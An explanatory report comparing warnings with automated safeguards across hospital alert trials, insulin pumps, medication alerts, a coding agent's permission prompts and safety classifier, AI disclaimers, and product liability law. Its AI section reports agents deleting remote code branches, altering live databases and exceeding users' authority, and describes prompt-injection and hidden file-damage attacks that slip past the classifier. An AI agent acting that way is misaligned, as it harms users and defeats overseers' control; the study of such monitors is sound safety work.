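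| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The death rates in the first row are almost equal before adjustment, but the alert could still have reduced deaths if patients became sicker during the trial. In an invented example, the alert always cuts deaths by 15%. In the first half of the trial, 2.5% of 8,000 patients on silent wards die, compared with 2.1% of 2,000 on wards with the alert. In the second half, when patients are sicker, 3.3% of 2,000 patients on silent wards die, compared with 2.8% of 8,000 on wards with the alert. The overall death rate is then about 2.7% with or without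 the alert, because most of the patients with the alert came later, when death rates were higher.

Something similar happened in SCREEN, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Covid-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients on wards with the alert and 5.2% of those on other wards, and patients on the alert wards were also more likely to have weakened immune systems. An adjustment was clearly necessary, but the whole estimated benefit depends on that adjustment being correct. In *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* (Sensible Medicine), a physician also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who died at home a week after discharge counted as a survivor.

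The benefit is also surprisingly large given how little the alert changed care. The alert went off for 14.6% of patients on the wards that displayed it, so if it saved one patient in 206 overall, it must have saved about one in 30 of those it flagged. Among flagged patients, it raised the share who got intravenous fluids within 12 hours from 6.8% to 14.4%, or about one extra patient in 13. The share tested for lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, rose from 10.3% to 14.2%. Nurses may also have watched flagged patients more closely in ways that the records don't show.

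The last three rows of the table suggest that the alert may have done some harm. On wards with the alert, 80.8% of flagged patients started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% on silent wards. *C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. Sensible Medicine interprets these results as signs of overtreatment. They could also mean that the adjustment did not fully allow for the sicker patients, in which case the true effect on deaths would be better than the estimate.

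All five hospitals in SCREEN ran a sepsis awareness campaign, and staff received training before the alert reached their wards. Managers could see how often nurses and doctors responded, and wards received feedback every two weeks. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged over 70% of the alerts. SCREEN therefore tested an alert combined with training and close management, so a hospital that installs only the software should expect a smaller effect.

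### Smaller sepsis trials

Another trial tested pages that reminded clinicians to finish the recommended care for sepsis, which includes tests, fluids and antibiotics within three hours. The hospital switched the pages on and off every seven days. Among 1,377 patients whose care was about to miss a deadline, clinicians ordered all the recommended care on time for 29.6% of patients with the pages and 21.1% without. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without.

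The pages may still have been useful despite this result. Patients received the full care on time in 22.7% of cases with the pages and 17.1% without, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. Even if full care cut a patient's risk of death by a quarter, this gain would lower overall mortality by only about 0.1 percentage points, and a trial would need well over a million patients to detect that. The pages could also do less than the SCREEN alert because they went only to clinicians who had already recognised that the patient probably had sepsis.

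An earlier trial of 1,123 ward patients found that sepsis alerts made no difference even to treatment. Within three hours of an alert, 35% of patients had new antibiotic orders, compared with 37% of those whose doctors saw no alert.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 patients. Its search ended before SCREEN appeared. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner. The estimate for deaths is close to SCREEN's, but the pooled trials were too small to show whether alerts helped.

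Reviews that include studies without random allocation are more favourable. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* estimates a 29% reduction in deaths from 36 studies, only six of them randomised. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* covers 22 studies and found a 19% reduction, according to Teeter (2024) in *Do Sepsis Alert Systems Work?*

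Arabi and colleagues point out that such figures can mislead because an alert also finds milder cases. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. It then installs an alert, which finds another 50 mild cases that doctors would have missed, and two of these patients die. Mortality among recognised patients falls from 20% to about 15%, although the alert has saved nobody. SCREEN avoided this problem by counting deaths among all ward patients, whether or not anyone thought they had sepsis.

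### Kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, seems well suited to an alert. It causes no symptoms at first, a routine blood test reveals it, and doctors often fail to record it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six American hospitals to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a message appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. It offered a set of low-risk tests but did not recommend a treatment for that patient.

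The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days in 21.3% of cases with the alert and 20.9% without it. Prescribers responded a little to the alert, ordering a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with it and 34.8% without it.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it. The researchers had planned to analyze each hospital separately and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data, so the difference is more likely to be due to chance than the P value of 0.003 suggests. But the death rate in those hospitals two years earlier was also 8.6%, so the comparison group's lower rate is unlikely to be just luck.

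Wilson and colleagues found no cause for the deaths. Extra fluids, the number of other alerts and the kind of clinician who received the message did not explain them. They suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit. The hospitals had waived patients' consent because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

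More specific alerts for kidney injury have not clearly worked better. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with recommended care in 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients' kidneys recovered no better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that named drugs that might be damaging the kidneys. Clinicians stopped those drugs more often, but the trial did not show that patients did better overall.

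*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths when alerts were used. Kidney injury worsened in fewer patients, but more patients received dialysis.

### Heart tracings and nurses' concerns

A trial in Taiwan produced a better result with an AI that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 15,965 patients to an alert group or a control group. The AI warned the doctor when it rated a patient in the alert group as having a very high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a 17% reduction in risk (confidence interval 1% to 30%), or about one fewer death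 for every 140 patients.

Most of the benefit came in patients with high-risk tracings, whose risk of death fell by 31%. This is reassuring, since an alert should not help patients whose doctors received no warning. The warned doctors also gave high-risk patients more intensive care. However, the warning did not include a possible cause of death, and nobody yet knows exactly how it saved lives. The confidence interval nearly includes no effect, and many of the researchers may profit from sales of the software.

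Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main outcome. Most measured an earlier step in care, such as whether doctors found more polyps.

Another AI trial from Taiwan tested an alert for a type of heart attack that requires doctors to reopen a blocked artery urgently. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that emergency patients waited a median of 82 minutes for this treatment with the alert and 96 minutes without it. The shorter wait doesn't show how many lives the alert saved.

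A trial published in 2025 tested CONCERN, a system that judges a patient's risk from nurses' behaviour. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on that patient more often and at unusual times. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. In the cluster-randomised trial, which covered 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system, and the American Medical Informatics Association reports that patients went home more than half a day sooner.

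Other hospitals need to repeat the trial before anyone relies on such a large effect from a score on a screen. More patients also went to intensive care unexpectedly. Liu, a clinician reviewing the trial, advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

### Why some alerts may have saved lives

Size explains part of the difference between these trials' results. SCREEN and CONCERN each had about 60,000 patients or hospital stays, and the electrocardiogram trial had 16,000. A trial with 1,000 or 2,000 patients would probably have missed benefits like those in SCREEN and the electrocardiogram trial. But size cannot explain the kidney results, since the trial by Wilson and colleagues had 6,030 high-risk patients and 8.9% died in each group.

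Differences in available treatment are a more convincing explanation. Doctors know how to treat a blocked artery, and every minute saved helps the patient. Sepsis treatments also work better when given early. Most kidney injury has no proven treatment, so doctors who are alerted to it sooner may be able to do little about it.

An alert also has to give doctors information they do not already have. The electrocardiogram AI detected a risk that doctors had not seen in the tracing, and CONCERN passed nurses' worries on to doctors. But the sepsis pages reminded clinicians about patients they had already identified.

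Requiring staff to follow up on a warning may also matter. In SCREEN, the nurse had to contact the doctor, the doctor had to record a judgement, and managers could see how often each ward's staff did so. The American kidney alert went to a median of seven prescribers per patient but not to nurses or pharmacists, and none of the prescribers had to take charge.

These explanations come from comparing trials after the results were known, and some evidence goes against them. The kidney alert with a package of care specified what doctors should do but did not help, while the electrocardiogram alert saved lives without naming a treatment. A better test would give every ward the same alert and vary only the training and follow-up. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a stepped-wedge trial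 of an AI that predicts cardiac arrest. The trial will add evidence about warnings of an emergency that needs treatment within minutes.

### How often doctors override medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unsuitable doses, and doctors override many of these warnings. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 drug interaction warnings in American primary care. Prescribers overrode about 60%, although the practices had already removed many unimportant warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate.

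If that sample were typical, prescribers would have wrongly dismissed about 19% of all the alerts. The true figure may differ, because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

Overall rates can hide large differences between types of alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts, and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at similar rates (77% and 78%), but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

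Prescribers dismissed a mostly needless type of warning and a mostly useful one at almost the same rate, which looks more like habit than judgement. However, reviewers have more time than a doctor with a patient in the room, and they judged the decisions without knowing whether each one would cause harm.

Medication alerts can still be worth having. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. In one exception, a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery, and surgical wound infections then increased. An alert that gives the wrong advice doesn't help patients, even if it improves compliance.

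### Blocking a dangerous pair of drugs

If doctors dismiss a useful warning, a hospital can make it harder to dismiss, for example by requiring a response. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this for warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and common painkillers that increase the risk of bleeding. Prescribers dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of ordinary ones, so requiring a response brought no improvement.

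Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to a hard stop on orders that would combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. In a trial with 1,981 clinicians, the computer blocked these orders for one group, with a separate route for exceptional cases. The other group worked under usual practice, with a warning from a pharmacist. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the alerts in the group with blocked orders and 13.5% in the group under usual practice.

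After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had not received a needed drug in time, according to Penn Medicine. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine said the delays harmed no one, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

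The trial's measure of success overstated how well the block worked. It counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed both drugs. Some infections respond best to this antibiotic, and a doctor can often manage the bleeding risk by monitoring the patient's blood more closely.

The four delays do not prove that the block did more harm than good. Across the 194 alerts in the blocked group, the block stopped about 85 more orders than usual practice would have, or about 21 for each delay found. The block was better for patients if 21 such orders would together have done more harm than one delayed treatment. The trial was too small to measure how much bleeding the block prevented, and the delays were much easier to see.

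A hard stop makes more sense when almost no patient needs what it blocks, such as a tenfold overdose of a drug with no legitimate use at that dose. Warfarin with this antibiotic did not meet that condition. For less clear cases, a hospital can add a modest obstacle, such as a password that doctors have to enter to override an alert. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes this requirement for interaction alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital.

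### Glucose alarms and insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes use both warnings and automated action at home. Their bodies make almost no insulin, so they have to supply it, often with a pump. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall, which can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. A sensor under the skin can sound an alarm when glucose is low, but a sleeping person may not hear it, and someone whose glucose is already very low may be too confused to respond.

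Some insulin pumps can stop delivery when a sensor's glucose reading falls below a set level. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested this for three months with 247 people who had a history of low glucose at night. Everyone had a pump and a sensor, but only one group's pumps could stop by themselves, for up to two hours. People in that group averaged 1.5 episodes of low glucose a week at night, compared with 2.2 in the other group. A measure combining the depth and length of the episodes was about 38% lower. Average glucose over the three months did not get worse.

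The insulin pump is well suited to automatic pausing because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. Glucose rises somewhat, and the user can correct it later. But pausing cannot prevent every episode of low glucose, because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours. A person who wakes to the alarm can eat sugar, which raises glucose much faster than stopping the pump does.

Newer pumps also increase insulin when glucose is high. This is riskier, because a false high reading could make the pump deliver insulin that the person does not need. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared such a system with a pump and sensor that left adjustments to the user. Among the 112 people with the automated system, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day. Among the 56 others,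 it stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low glucose.

Both trials measured the effect of adding automated action for people who already have a glucose sensor. They assigned the systems at random, so they provide stronger evidence for automated action than the comparisons of cars do. They do not show that people could do without alarms. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a problem with the pump's insulin delivery. Software cannot clear a blocked tube, so the pump still needs an alarm that can wake the user.

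## AI assistants that ask permission or warn of their own errors

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as answer questions. Programmers use agents to write software, and in doing this work an agent may edit files, install programs or delete data. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents that show why. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote server, and another tried to alter a live database. An agent may also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection.

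A permission prompt appears whenever the agent is about to take a certain type of action, whether or not that action is dangerous, so it is not quite a warning. Because nothing checks the actions for danger first, the share of prompts that concern a real danger is the same as the share of those actions that are dangerous, which is low.

If the user ignores a permission prompt, the agent waits, so the prompt fails only when the user approves something they should have refused. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, but most commands are harmless, so most of those approvals must be right. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

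### Anthropic's comparison of people with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic switched the default for Claude Code on several of its plans to a different design, called auto mode. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. A second AI model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else, including most commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

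Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared permission prompts with a classifier that blocks dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

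| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had to pass both checks, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or about 90%, which is hardly better than the classifier alone. The testers added little because the classifier had already stopped most of the commands they refused. They were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only six of those 116, when a refusal rate of 13.6% would have produced about 16.

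Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline fits the laboratory evidence on habituation. But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may have already formed the habit of approving in their own work.

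Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model then graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

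### Weaknesses in the comparison

The testers worked in a test environment, so a bad approval could not harm them. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, and would also know better which commands the work requires. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were not subtle. The figure for working programmers could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier.

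The experiment's results don't include how often the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands. This is a serious gap, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic employees. A wrong block also does little harm, because the agent normally tries another way. When needless action does so little harm, the expected-value approach favours automated action over a warning, even if the classifier is wrong fairly often.

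The figures from real use are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. If that share was more than about 2.6 times as high for automatic sessions as for manual ones, automatic sessions would have the higher rate of serious harm overall.

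Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so it benefits commercially if users stop approving each command. This commercial interest is a reason to seek independent tests, but not to dismiss a result this large.

Anthropic's earlier writing is more cautious than the headline comparison. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because it identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment measured what people do with ordinary prompts, so it cannot show how well a careful reviewer would do.

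### Independent tests of the classifier

In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. A firm hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Auto mode accounts for little of this, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it. Willison worries about attacks that can't be detected from the agent's commands. For example, a project's instructions might tell the agent to fetch some files with an ordinary-looking tool that steals the user's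 data.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The classifier was another company's model, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent, so the study tests auto mode's design more than the product. Even so, the benefit is much smaller than the experiment with clearly dangerous commands would suggest.

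The classifier missed the hidden damage because it judged the command without seeing what the command would do. People have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned approvals off or otherwise let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a routine-looking setup script allows everything in it to run.

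Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper to supply the missing information. It first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files the command changes and what connections it attempts. A model then compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects it. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and it blocked 2.0% of matching safe tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. The same model made the decisions in both versions, so better evidence accounts for the improvement. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent message, so the researchers had to cut off network access.

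Ambiguous requests are also hard for the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on tasks such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (20%). In 51 of the 115 cases, the agent had edited a project file directly, which the classifier does not check. The 81% is not the miss rate in everyday work, because the test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and used a version from April 2026 that Anthropic has since strengthened. But the results show that a classifier can recognise an obviously destructive command and may still fail to identify whose job the user meant. Users know which job they meant, so they might have caught these errors.

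### Asking less often and about larger choices

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so the same people who approve almost every prompt are evidently willing to refuse an agent's proposals.

This might be because plans are rarer than prompts and come at a natural pause. Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted, while a prompt often requires them to work out what a line of code will do. The 39% shows that users are paying attention, which is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and Anthropic has not shown that they reject riskier plans more often.

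Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and their answers fit this explanation. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% had done so because of a risky command. Asked when an agent should check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose unclear instructions.

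Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without a close look (61% versus 67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% versus 43%). These answers are self-reports. Heavy users may also both hear of more problems and approve more actions, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The finding gives little support to the idea that telling people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

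An experiment with people outside the software industry suggests that asking less often is not enough either. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

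A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went too far, they approved two thirds of them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the seven such actions, yet they felt as much in control as the other groups did.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the consequences in plain language. But the two rates are not really comparable, because the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, while some of Yan's seven actions were mild. A person may reasonably accept an unrequested call to confirm a flight, for example, as 88% of those who approved every action did.

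The second group's result matters for auto mode because the model had identified every action that went too far, and users then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred to users, it would have stopped all seven, along with three that the task required. A similar calculation for Anthropic's experiment gives a worse result. If the classifier had flagged its 937 commands and let the testers decide, and they had responded as they did to ordinary prompts, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped. This figure is pessimistic, since a rare, specific warning would surely get more attention than a routine prompt, but it shows how much can depend on who makes the final decision. For the worst cases, such as sending secrets outside the company, auto mode has a hard block that users can get past only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

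### Disclaimers on AI answers

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Like a permission prompt, the notice appears every time, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. It can make them more sceptical in general, but that helps only if the additional answers they reject are more often wrong than right.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), presented at a conference in 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson measured both effects in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, chosen so that good and bad advice were about equally common, and answered again. One group saw only the advice. A second group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. A third group saw the words where the model's uncertainty was highest highlighted in red,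 and a fourth got reasoning that implied the answer without stating it.

The researchers summarised people's judgement with the ratio

A = (share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed).

Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad has an A of 1. A person who follows 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad has an A of 2. A disclaimer that halves both shares would leave A at 2, because the person would trust advice less without getting better at telling good from bad.

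On the logic questions, only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio, as people who saw it followed less of the bad advice and more of the good. The highlighting and the implied answers also made people follow less bad advice, but seemed to make them follow less good advice too. On the bean jars, nothing improved the ratio. No group was measurably more accurate than the group with plain advice. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice, but would have reached 62% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model.

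The disclaimer worked on one task, but each person saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade with repetition, as happens with other alarms. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Experiments in which half the advice is wrong also make general scepticism look more useful than it is. Suppose a disclaimer makes people reject a random 20 of 100 answers and use their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. If the AI is right half the time, they lose four correct answers and gain six, for a net gain of two. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they lose 7.6 and gain 0.6, for a net loss of seven. The more accurate the AI is, the more a disclaimer has to help people identify which answers are wrong.

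### Stated uncertainty

A system that shows how uncertain each answer is could in principle provide that help, because the signal would vary with the risk of error. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who each answered eight hard medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group got no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

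| Uncertainty shown for | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | No clear change |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Individual words | 64.8% | 73.0% | No clear change |

None of the three displays made people detectably more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Scores for each reasoning step made people less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because the scores seemed like enough of a check, much as people take an alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

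The scores may not have been good enough. They came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The shading on words is also a poor guide because it shows how likely the model was to choose a particular word, which can be low when several words would do equally well and high when the whole claim is false. A model whose stated confidence closely matched its accuracy might give better results, but the experiment could not test that.

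Giving people something to check may work better than telling them to be careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. Contradictions within a wrong explanation and links to sources were both associated with less reliance on wrong answers. But links help only people who open them, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer.

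## How the law treats a warning

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may help the company in court even if it does little to help users. A clear warning is usually a good defence against a claim that nobody told the user about a danger, but it is much weaker against a claim that the maker should have removed the danger from the design.

### Design and warning in American law

American product liability law treats an inadequate warning and a defective design as separate defects. If a car's collision tone is too quiet to hear over the radio and the driver hits a stopped vehicle, the driver can sue because the warning was inadequate. If the tone is loud but comes too late for anyone to respond, the driver can argue instead that the car should have been designed to brake on its own.

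Courts once gave warnings more weight than they do now. Under the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), a seller could assume that people would read and obey a warning, so a product that was safe if they did was not defective. Courts often follow the Restatements, which are summaries of American law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics.

The Third Restatement's volume on product liability (1998) dropped that assumption. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A maker that can reasonably remove a risk through design has to do so, and may not substitute a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. This rule, which is enforced through lawsuits, is close to the safety engineers' order of preference. The Institute adopted it because a warning may not reach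 the user, and users may be inattentive or have little motivation to obey.

The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule in 1998, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic, Roberto Martinez, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. The tyre had a clear and correct label warning against this, with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court still upheld the judgment against the manufacturer because there was evidence that a different bead, the part that holds a tyre to its wheel, would have prevented the explosion.

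A car that only warns is not automatically defective under this rule. The alternative design must make the product safer overall, so a court must also consider any new dangers it would bring. Someone hurt in a car that only sounded a tone could point to the crashes that automatic braking would have prevented. The manufacturer could reply with the price of the brakes and the crashes that false braking would cause. An expected-value comparison uses much the same quantities, but a court would consider them only after an injury.

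A warning can be enough when no reasonable design would remove the danger. The standard example is a useful drug with side effects. Its manufacturer usually meets its duty by warning the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient's condition and can weigh the risk. This reasoning resembles Billings's argument about pilots.

States do not have to follow the Restatement. In 2015, Florida's supreme court declined to make injured people prove that a better design existed. It kept an older test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, a company's advertising can matter as much as its warnings, since both affect what consumers expect.

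### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

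Tesla's owner's manual warned drivers to stay attentive with their hands on the wheel, and to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways, which this road was not. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. He testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

The judge let the jury consider both defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, rather than relying on a warning in the manual, and could have monitored drivers' attention better.

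In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Claims Journal, 2026). It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

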